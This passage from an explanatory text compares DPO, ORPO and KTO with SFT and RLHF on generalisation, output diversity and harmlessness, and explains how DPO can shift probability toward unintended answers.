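On generalization, DPO was about as good as RLHF for news summaries. On diversity, it fell between SFT and PPO but kept less variety than GRPO, so whether it falls between SFT and RLHF depends on the RLHF method. The starting point also matters. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, which had no RLHF stage, DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity in one line and only 4% in another. On harmlessness, DPO was safer than PPO in Janiak and colleagues' test but far less safe in the unfiltered version of Xu and colleagues'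 experiment.

The ORPO variant is closest to SFT by design, because it keeps the SFT loss and uses no reference model. The KTO variant is similar to DPO, because it scores each answer by the same implicit reward, measured against the model's average divergence from the reference model.

DPO therefore combines features of SFT and RLHF, but its behavior doesn't necessarily fall between theirs. It has a weakness that neither method shares to the same degree. SFT specifies which answer should gain probability, and RLHF scores the answers that gain it, but DPO lowers the losing answer's probability with no check on which answers gain it instead. This is harmless when the answers in each pair are distinct and resemble what the model writes. Otherwise, it can leave the model worse than SFT would.
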